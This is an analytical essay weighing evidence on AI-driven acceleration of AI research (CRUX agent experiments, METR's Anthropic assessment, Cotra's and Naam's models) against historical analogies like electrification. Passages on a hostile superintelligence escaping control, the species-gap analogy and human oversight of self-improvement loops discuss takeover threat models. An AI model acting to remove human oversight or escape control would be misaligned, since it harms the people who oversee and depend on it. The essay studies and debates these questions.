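Each line needs something that the line above doesn't guarantee. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. A company could also automate a whole research process without making faster progress, if the process pursued the wrong ideas. And a cycle of improvement can slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

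Narayanan was responding to a chart in which Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also uses this estimate. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The highest level of automation on the chart was at 0%. Narayanan takes that level to mean full autonomy on single tasks, which is still far from a model that builds its own successor.

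Code output is an even weaker measure of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

### The argument from mathematics

The critics' case for an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. AI research is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI can do it.
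2. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, and much of AI research is like that.
3. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher day and night, so it can get far more research done than its staff could.
4. The research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again.
5. The improvements are general, so AI soon gets better at other work too.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and superintelligence by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven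 with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours.

Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without this ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want a training method that works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Testing hundreds of plausible methods would therefore be worth much more to an AI company than working through minor conjectures is to mathematics.

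Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its inventors published it in 2017, after other researchers had found its central component, attention, useful for handling long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. A persistent AI with knowledge of all the relevant work might have done so. But the right combination looks obvious only in hindsight. In 2015 researchers could have tried many other combinations, and each test would have taken computing power.

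The claim Patel's critics attack most is that a computer can check AI research. Cindy Wu argued in a post on X that a company must first turn a vague aim into a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. In a later conversation, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist. A company can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve one such measure also tend to help with other tasks. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, but it also turned out to be good at writing and generating images. Developers first refined "reasoning" models on school mathematics and simple programs.

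Wu also pointed out that somebody has to supply the data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expert knowledge of other subjects. This is a good answer to Wu's point for pre-training, where the raw text already exists, but a weaker one for skills such as legal strategy, because somebody still has to find out what good work looks like.

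One of Patel's readers objected that AI was doing nothing like this in their own job. Patel largely agrees, and says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But the argument only requires AI to be very good at AI research, not at most jobs. AI research would then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Low scores on freelance projects therefore don't refute Patel's argument, but evidence that AI does badly at AI research would.

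### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of that kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their project, CRUX, tests AI agents on long tasks that have no automatic score, and Narayanan is one of its core members. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model.

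For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they lacked judgement about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up each of its early ideas after small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work.

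The agents could also send their drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a referee. In fifteen rounds, the referee never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it made most of the same mistakes and also contributed nothing new.

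Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had spent months on their own answers and may have preferred those. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the reviewers' main complaints, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failed tests, don't seem to be matters of taste. Before the experiments began, the team recorded predictions from twelve collaborators. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

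The study is strong evidence against the claim that AI in summer 2026 could run a whole research process. It is weaker evidence against Patel's view, because a company that wants cheaper training doesn't need a publishable paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. In his September note, Narayanan also puts little weight on the agents' lack of creativity and judgement, since developers may soon overcome it.

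Critics can even draw some encouragement from the harsh AI referee, which criticised the papers for many of the same reasons as the human experts. If AI can tell good research from bad, companies can use its judgments to train agents, much as they now train them on problems with known answers. But both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the referee can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

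### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI research is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks with the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

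The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They are based mainly on how fast Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index has grown since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
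| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, at 1.9 times its old pace. The estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

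METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

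METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at the company described "signs of life". Progress seems to have become much faster before AI could run the research process, so AI can speed up a company whose researchers still make all the important decisions. The process automation on Narayanan's list therefore isn't a necessary stage on the way to faster progress.

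*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses another of METR's findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster too.

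Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary study. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Salvaggio notes that the findings appeared about two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, when news of faster progress could help raise the price.

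Anthropic's own statements, however, don't simply exaggerate how much AI speeds up its research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was only just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic had some reason to keep its estimate below two, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Cotra, who explains this threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks the company has already crossed it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that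 Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The findings also surprised people who already expected fast progress. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They were surprised partly because outsiders see only the models that companies release. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Without them, people could still argue that one unusually strong model had interrupted a steady trend.

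### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace is a bigger feat than it sounds, because researchers' work is only one of the things that drive progress. In Cotra's model, the capability of AI depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth rates of quantities that multiply each other add up. If better methods normally provide a share s of the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires methods to improve x times as fast, where

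(1 − s) + s·x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

Methods have to improve three times as fast if they provide half of the growth, and two and a half times as fast if they provide two thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, later widened to between 2 and 3 because METR's numbers are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed supply of experiments, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so after several months even more labour is needed. Cotra's best guess is about ten times as much, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares the tenfold increase to researchers living through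 ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

This calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the factor of ten isn't independent evidence that it did. The result also depends heavily on how well faster thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally and substitute for each other as poorly as code and human effort do in Demirer and colleagues' estimates. Then even infinitely fast researchers would speed up discovery by only 26%, far too little to double progress. So either AI helps researchers learn much more from each experiment, or much of the acceleration came from something else. The evidence that Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress, which may well bear on this.

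If the speed-up continues to grow, it may compound. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But the extrapolation is based on a single year of acceleration at one company, and it holds only if each gain in capability adds at least as much speed as the last one.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

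Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more computing power and organisational investment.

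Anthropic may use AI more effectively. The difference may also come from an unusually slow earlier pace at Anthropic, which METR lists among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. In that case, some of the doubling would be catching up, and Google DeepMind would have had less catching up to do.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. In the interview, the term meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is closer to task delegation than to a self-sustaining cycle. Both statements can be true if good ideas are getting harder to find, because a company may then need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. A large contribution from AI is therefore consistent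 with a steady line on a chart, and doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, makes the sceptical case by weighing better tools against harder problems. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. But keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth.

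A simplified model shows what such a number means. Suppose that every unit of progress makes AI a better researcher, and that this leads to another k units. Those lead to k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the loop sustains itself. A loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point has a k between 0.1 and 0.2.

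| Strength of the loop (k) | Total progress for each unit of outside effort |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Naam published this estimate in September, partly on the grounds that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings appeared less than six weeks later. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, k is about 0.4 in this model, well above Naam's range. If the more cautious figure of 1.4 is right and AI again accounts for 80% of the extra speed, k is about 0.2, at the top of the range. Both values are well below 1. These conversions are rough, partly because some effects of recent progress haven't had time to appear.

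More important, k rises as AI takes over more of the research and falls as the remaining ideas become harder to find. Patel and Cotra's argument requires only that the loop get stronger faster than the problems get harder, even if it doesn't sustain itself today. Naam expects the difficulty to grow faster, but also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion. Cotra and Naam agree that discoveries get harder, and repeated measurements like METR's would help settle which effect is larger.

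### Limits outside the system

Narayanan's main reply, in the September note, is that recursive self-improvement wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence even if somebody achieved it, because the bottlenecks are external. A better model could still learn from patients, customers and courts only as fast as they respond.

This argument is stronger for the later effects of AI than for AI research itself. An AI company can train and test a model on its own computers without waiting for a hospital. It must still wait for chips, power stations and the experiments themselves, but Patel's measures of progress mostly don't depend on the outside world. Narayanan can answer that these measures aren't the same as ability in real work. The dispute then returns to whether gains on verifiable tasks carry over to open-ended ones. METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks and calls the link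 to broader ability uncertain.

Narayanan also points to software as a precedent. Teams that use AI to write nearly all their code still need engineers, though many people had expected software output to explode at that point. Narayanan therefore expects no sudden change as AI comes to lead all the research tasks on Anthropic's chart. METR's estimates suggest that AI research may gain more from AI than software has. Developers with a full set of AI tools produced 30% more releases in Demirer and colleagues' data, while Anthropic's benchmark progress rose by about 90%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic has better access to its own models than anyone else. But if the gap is real, software is a poor guide to what will happen inside an AI company.

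Another objection is what Narayanan calls the "production-progress paradox". In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since researchers who consult the same few models may pursue the same ideas. People can see immediately that they are producing more, but can judge only in retrospect whether a field has advanced, so they end up pursuing output rather than progress.

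One objection is that AI could help researchers run more experiments without making more progress. Anthropic's accelerating scores seem to be evidence against this, because they measure what its models can do and not how many experiments its researchers run. They are weaker evidence if progress on benchmarks is the wrong goal. A field can also keep improving for years on a method that eventually stops working, and researchers who all take advice from similar models would be slow to find the alternative. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies that rely most on AI for research. The objection is reasonable but hard to test while the scores are still rising.

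### How Narayanan and Kapoor came to study self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in their April 2025 essay, and the critics considered this its largest omission. By August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were running the CRUX experiments to test whether agents could do AI research.

In the September note, Narayanan went further, treating a closed loop of self-improvement as a danger in itself. Narayanan argued that people don't need to approve every task as long as they can oversee the process at enough points. The human bottleneck is therefore good for safety, and "full" self-improvement could remove it. Narayanan considered regulating such a loop more important and more practical than limiting the computing power used in training, and welcomed a statement by OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

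In November, Kapoor and colleagues made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first of four research questions for their new organisation, STABL (the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab). They say they are studying the subject because they disagree with the usual forecasts, and they want early warning if those forecasts turn out to be right. They still conclude that human and organisational change will set the pace, but their wish for early warning suggests they aren't sure that self-improvement makes no difference to that conclusion.

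Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the CRUX experiments regularly with newer models, but their access depends partly on the companies they want to check. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model in the summer because Anthropic had deliberately limited the public version's ability to do advanced AI research. They were still trying to get access to the unrestricted version when they published.

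## The historical comparisons each side draws

Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong bottlenecks outside AI and expect humans to keep control of it, so they compare AI with technologies that spread slowly and had no aims of their own. Their critics expect AI to act for itself and to speed up its own development. Hardly any past technology did either, so the critics often compare AI with a species, a workforce or a spy agency.

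### Electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main comparison is with electric power in factories. They take it from the economic historian Paul David, who used it to explain a puzzle the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David argued that the same had once been true of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

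A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to an article on the History News Network. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but American factories switched slowly. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives these figures for the share of the factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors.

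| Date | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1920s | Over 50% |

Even owners who switched often gained little, because they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930. Giving each machine its own motor saved energy, but Devine considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour.

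The savings came mostly from the new layout. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's argument, explains that without heavy shafts overhead, owners could build lighter, single-story factories. They could place machines in the order the work required and repair one section while the rest kept running. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that firms also had to learn how to run such a plant through experiments across many industries. Workers got more freedom to make decisions, so firms had to hire and train them differently. David found that individual motors spread alongside a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, nearly 40 years after Edison's first station.

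If AI follows this pattern, firms will first use it within their old routines and gain little. They will gain much more once they have redesigned the work, which will take decades. But the software firm that moved much of its code review from people to AI did so in only months, and this was arguably the start of such a redesign.

The difference may be partly because a factory owner with a sound building had good reason to keep it until it wore out, while an office that reorganises its work has less to tear down. AI may also be able to help a firm reorganise, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone plan the new factory.

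The 40-year figure is also less certain than it looks. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the surge partly to a new kind of factory built around the dynamo and partly to changes in management, the labour market and the wider economy of the 1920s. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David warned that the analogy has many limitations if taken literally, and stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances. It is also unclear when AI's 40 years began. They end in 2062 if the equivalent of Edison's first station was ChatGPT's release in 2022, but they are already over if it was the first commercial expert systems of the early 1980s.

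Factories had decades of disappointing results and then a surge within ten years, which someone extrapolating from the productivity figures of 1915 would have missed. Small gains from AI today are therefore consistent with either a long wait or an imminent surge. David described a kind of long-sightedness in technology enthusiasts, who see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles in front of them. He thought cynics made the opposite mistake when they dismissed a technology because early hopes had failed.

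### Computers, the internet and nuclear power

Computers are a closer match for AI than electricity is, because one machine can do many kinds of work. According to David, computing equipment provided under 2% of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment in 1979 and over 18% by 1992. Yet growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

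David had argued since 1989 that the benefits of computers would come late, as they had with electricity. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which supports his view, but it slowed again in the following decade. People may also have expected too much of computers. By some estimates, computers and communications equipment added more to growth in the last quarter of the twentieth century than steam power had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity.

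David thought the computer's generality was partly to blame for the delay. In the 1970s some firms bought machines made only for word processing, which were good at producing contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced those machines in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but adapting a general machine to a particular task took a lot of work. An employee who wanted to write a letter had to deal with style sheets, file servers and backups. Firms tended to start with whatever required the least reorganisation, and many used a personal computer mainly as a terminal for the old mainframe.

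A general tool is easy to start using, but somebody still has to fit it to the work. This complicates the AI Futures Project's argument that AI is easy to adopt because it is so general. The project can answer that AI can do some of the fitting itself. For example, a language model can read a firm's style guide and follow it, which a personal computer couldn't do.

Both camps agree, in a joint statement by Kapoor and colleagues, that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. They note that people now book flights and bank on websites, and that anyone who tried to predict the internet's effects in 1990 would have missed whole categories of change. The AI 2027 forecasters expect something more important than any earlier technology to follow very soon after AI has effects on that scale, so they apply the comparison only to the first few years.

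The internet also shows that governments can ease a bottleneck. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with helping people trust online commerce. But the internet is a poor guide to AI that does the work itself, because it mostly connected people who then did the work.

When discussing the danger of an AI arms race, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power. They think nuclear weapons, which others often choose, are the wrong comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country where it happens. In many countries, fear of accidents caused a backlash that badly held back the nuclear power industry. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have no obvious reason to compete by adopting unsafe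 AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of this argument. The AI Futures Project replies that it can't be left out, because the American armed forces depend on models from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google. A government that fears falling behind in a military race may therefore refuse to regulate those companies. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, because a hospital and an army can use the same AI model, while a power station is no use as a weapon.

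### Species, workers and spies

Several of the critics' analogues are not technologies, because the critics expect AI to choose its own goals and finish a week's work unaided. No steam engine or personal computer did either, so critics who give AI a high score for autonomy have to look for comparisons among things that already act for themselves. This choice is consistent with their score, but it leaves them with much less evidence. Economic historians have measured the spread of many technologies, but nobody has measured what happens when a new and more capable kind of agent joins an economy.

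The boldest comparison is with the gap between species. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes this in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, and sees Vinge's ideas behind the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about the size of the gap by comparing Mozart with a tree shrew.

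Narayanan and Kapoor reject ranking species by intelligence because they think intelligence has too many dimensions to measure on a single scale. The project answers with a half-serious 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A long, thin snake may be hard to compare with a person in size, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This is a good reply to the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will exceed human intelligence that clearly.

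If the species comparison holds, people will lose control of AI, though the comparison can't be used to predict when. Its main weakness is that people design AI, test it in laboratories and decide how much power to give it, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans. The comparison works only if AI becomes so capable that these advantages stop mattering, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

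A second comparison is with new workers. In their joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues describe strong AGI as "humans in the cloud". The AI Futures Project imagines workers as capable as Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli combined, who think many times faster than people and whom a company can copy at will. This comparison follows from high scores for both autonomy and generality. A firm that hires such a worker doesn't have to redesign itself as the factories did, because the worker can learn how the firm already operates.

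Both sides accept this comparison for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. The AI 2027 forecasters agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, though they think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. So electricity and "humans in the cloud" can both be good comparisons, for different periods. The two sides disagree about how soon the period of normal technology will end and whether it can end suddenly.

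The closest historical case to AI workers is probably a large wave of immigration. Immigrants can start work quickly, but they need housing and tools, and employers have to learn to trust them. AI workers would need chips and electricity, and employers would have to decide what to let them do. Even workers who don't require a redesigned workplace could therefore take time to change an economy, though much less than electricity took.

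The AI Futures Project's comparison with a spy agency concerns safety rather than speed. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password and some caution with email will probably stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. The project likens a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, and Narayanan and Kapoor's safety measures to the password.

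Ordinary security works because defenders can usually assume that some parties, such as an email filter, are certain not to work against them, that no attacker will spend a government's budget on them, and that the law protecting them will still exist after an attack. A hostile superintelligence could make all three assumptions false. Intelligence agencies, which can't make the first two either, put great effort into checking that their own staff are loyal. The project regards this as the equivalent of alignment, and would rather make sure that AI never becomes an enemy than try to defend against one.

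This comparison needs the highest scores of all, because the AI must have its own aims and be far more capable than its overseers. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than the project admits. Intelligence agencies limit what each officer can see and watch for unusual behaviour, because they know that some traitors will pass every check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kinds of control for AI.

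### Two readings of the Industrial Revolution

Both sides use the Industrial Revolution, but they care about different features of it.

| | Normal-technology reading | Transformative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that matters | What people did for a living | How fast the economy grew |
| What changed | Machines took over most physical work, and people moved to other jobs | Growth became many times faster and stayed that way |
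| What to expect from AI | Machines take over most cognitive tasks, and people direct them | Growth becomes many times faster again |

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Machines already do vastly more physical work than all of humanity, and people still have jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most jobs involve more than their most visible task. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their trucks, secure the freight, deal with customers and do paperwork. Levy expects much of this work to be far harder to automate than driving on a highway.

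"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will cause social harms comparable to those of industrialisation. Industrialisation crowded people into cities, where many worked in harsh conditions, and it produced both great inequality and the socialist movements that opposed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is weakest on what work people would do next. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work because machines couldn't do it. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at learning whatever new tasks appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the joint statement, so their comparison depends on strong AGI being a long way off.

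The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for the other reading in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided two million years of estimated world output into three periods, dominated by hunting, farming and industry, and found that output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He took this as weak evidence that within a century a new period might begin in which output doubles in days. Even a much smaller change, from 3% annual growth to 30%, would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

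On this reading, self-improvement could drive another acceleration, because copies of an AI researcher could multiply far faster than any human population. But two earlier accelerations are very few to extrapolate from, and the estimates for early periods are rough. The Industrial Revolution also took generations.

Both readings of the Industrial Revolution are accurate. Growth became much faster, the change took decades, and people kept working. Which reading is the better guide to AI depends on whether AI can do the research that drives growth and whether people still have to direct it, so more research on eighteenth-century Britain won't settle the question.

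Narayanan and Kapoor also use the Industrial Revolution to explain why they stop their forecast where they do. They argue that someone at its start could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project notes that industrialisation and electrification were 50 to 100 years apart, and guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar wait in mind. It replies that people should prepare now even if the wait is that long, because today's children will have to deal with the result.

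### Growthers, base-raters and reference classes

Another of the project's comparisons is about how people reason. In early March 2020, in *How Fast Will the New Coronavirus Spread?* (Bloomberg Opinion), the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the Covid-19 debate. "Growthers" looked at the rate of spread. Some scientists thought cases were doubling about every seven days, which would turn 100 cases into roughly 100,000 in ten weeks. "Base-raters" asked how often such disasters had happened before. Major pandemics had been rare, and the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out.

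Cowen took both camps seriously. The political scientist Philip Tetlock had found that starting from base rates often beats expert judgement, because most of the world doesn't change very quickly. But base rates had not helped people foresee the 2008 financial crisis. Cowen admitted he was growing more concerned but didn't choose a side, and the growthers turned out to be right.

The AI Futures Project sees Narayanan and Kapoor as base-raters, who treat catastrophic misalignment as too speculative to be a priority. It acknowledges that one success proves little, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, when nothing happened. It argues that people who are very unsure whether something is safe shouldn't act as if they were sure. That is sound advice, but to estimate how likely the danger is, we would need to know how often growthers have been right across many such scares.

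An epidemic is a better comparison for AI's capabilities than for its spread. METR has found that the length of tasks AI can finish has doubled steadily, much like the number of cases in an epidemic. But a virus can spread without anyone choosing to catch it, while a firm has to decide to use AI and then work out how. Cowen also noted that no epidemic keeps doubling forever, since people become immune and change their behaviour. Naam makes a similar argument about AI research when he says that ideas get harder to find.

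Narayanan and Kapoor may seem inconsistent about base rates. To estimate a probability from past events, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of sufficiently similar cases. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been millions of them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, and that estimates of it are only personal judgements. Yet they forecast AI's spread from electricity, computers and the internet, assuming that the usual patterns apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. A critic can ask why AI is similar enough to electricity to forecast its spread but not its dangers.

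Narayanan and Kapoor have a good defence, because the two questions need different evidence. Several general-purpose technologies have spread through whole economies, and each took decades. No technology has escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe, so there are no cases from which to calculate how often this happens. Similarly, a doctor can say that most new drugs take years to get through trials without being able to give the probability of a side effect nobody has ever seen. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the past only to set a default and describe a typical outcome, and they attach no probabilities to either forecast.

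The same defence applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's use of steamboats, garment factories and nuclear power when they discuss safety. Those cases show how companies and governments tend to behave when safety is expensive. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim they do.

But the two questions aren't fully separate. AI might not belong in the same class as electricity and computers, for example because it improves itself or acts on its own aims. If this is likely, the slow forecast fails, and the risk of catastrophe is probably higher too. Narayanan and Kapoor call their slow forecast the median outcome, so they must think a fast transformation is at most 50% likely. No reference class supports that probability judgement any better than it supports the estimates they reject.

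They can reply that this judgement is very loose. It is compatible with either a 2% or a 40% chance of a fast transformation, and a government would want to act very differently in the two cases. So they aren't contradicting themselves when they make it but refuse to give a precise number. But they can't treat the slow forecast as well supported and the chance of an exception as unknowable, because the forecast depends on that chance.

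The AI Futures Project finds a related inconsistency that is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act on harms such as the erosion of social trust, though nobody has a reference class or a precise model for those either. They also give nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, yet the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. If governments can prepare for nuclear war when estimates vary that much, disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't enough reason to give it a low priority.

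### AI as a social technology

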